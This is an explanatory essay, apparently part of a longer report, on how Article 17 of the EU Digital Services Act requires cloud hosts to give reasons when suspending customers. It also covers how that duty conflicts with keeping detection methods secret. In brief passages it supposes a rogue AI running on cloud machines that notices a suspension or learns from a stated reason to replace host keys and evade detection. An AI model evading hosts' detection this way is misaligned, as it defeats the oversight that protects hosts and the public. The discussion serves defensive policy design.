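In the European Union, a host that suspends a customer may have to explain why. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires hosting services to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for certain restrictions, including suspending an account or part of a service. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, hosting services include cloud and web hosting.

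The duty applies when the host acts because information the customer provided is illegal or breaks the host's terms. Stolen weights or forbidden agent software stored on a machine would probably count. A suspension based only on a doubtful payment card might not. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, the statement is due no later than the day the restriction starts, and must cover:

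- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- any use of automated means
- the law or contract term the host relied on
- how the customer can challenge the decision

Article 17 has no general exception for security investigations. It exempts hosts that don't know the customer's contact details, cases of deceptive high-volume commercial content, and official orders against illegal content under Article 9. The customer still has a right to be told about such an order, but the authority can decide when. A host that wanted to delay notice could therefore ask an authority for an order, but it would have to identify specific illegal content.

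The law gives cloud customers less help with appeals. Only online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, have to run a free complaint system whose decisions are not solely automated. A host that only stores data must still apply its terms proportionately and tell the customer about any available remedy, including the courts. Unless it is a small firm, it must also publish yearly figures on its moderation, including complaints, reversals and the possible error rate of its automated tools. These error rates would help anyone judging a flag, if hosts measured them well.

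A Dutch case shows how a provider can fail a customer by giving vague reasons. In October 2023, X's automated system against child sexual exploitation restricted a user who had posted about the privacy effects of a proposed EU law on the subject. X took three months to identify the post responsible, and lifted the restriction after a review. The Amsterdam District Court found X's messages too vague to meet Article 17 and rejected its argument that it handled too much content to comply (van de Kerkhof and Goanta, 2024, *Shadowbanned on X*). The court awarded the user $1.87 in damages but did not formally declare a breach of Article 17, because he had learned the reasons during the case.

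Techdirt criticised the ruling, arguing that a company can't quietly restrict a bad actor if it has to announce the restriction. *An end to shadow banning?* (Leerssen, 2023) describes the underlying conflict as between two views of moderation. The first is administration under rules, where people need to know the reasons for a decision in order to appeal it, and the second is a security contest, where giving reasons helps opponents adapt. A notified offender might open new accounts or work out by trial and error how the company detects them.

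This conflict is much smaller when the measure is a suspension. Leerssen points out that suspensions are generally obvious to the people affected, and a rogue AI would notice that its machine had stopped. Giving notice of a suspension therefore reveals little unless the notice includes the reasons, which are the sensitive part. Secret network limits are harder to reconcile with a duty to give notice, because they work partly because the customer doesn't know about them. Logging from outside the machine doesn't restrict the service, so Article 17 probably doesn't require notice of it.

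The law requires reasons that are as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances and that let the customer use the available remedies. This leaves some room to protect detection methods. A host could tell a customer that their machine has the same host key as one used in an attack, without revealing how it found the match or what else it checks. An innocent customer could then point to the public image the key came from. Anthropic's notice to Belo cited a "high volume of signals", which gave Belo nothing to answer. A rogue operator would learn from the fuller reason to replace its host keys, but this drawback is small if the hosts have already acted together.

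An operation also doesn't need to be kept equally secret from everyone. Microsoft did not tell No-IP about its plan because the botnets' operators might have heard of it and moved. EFF replied that this justified hiding the plan from the operators but not from No-IP, which could have corrected Microsoft's mistakes. Microsoft later accepted that No-IP had not been knowingly involved. Cloud hosts could likewise check that a reseller or agency is genuine, then warn it before suspending hundreds of its clients' accounts.
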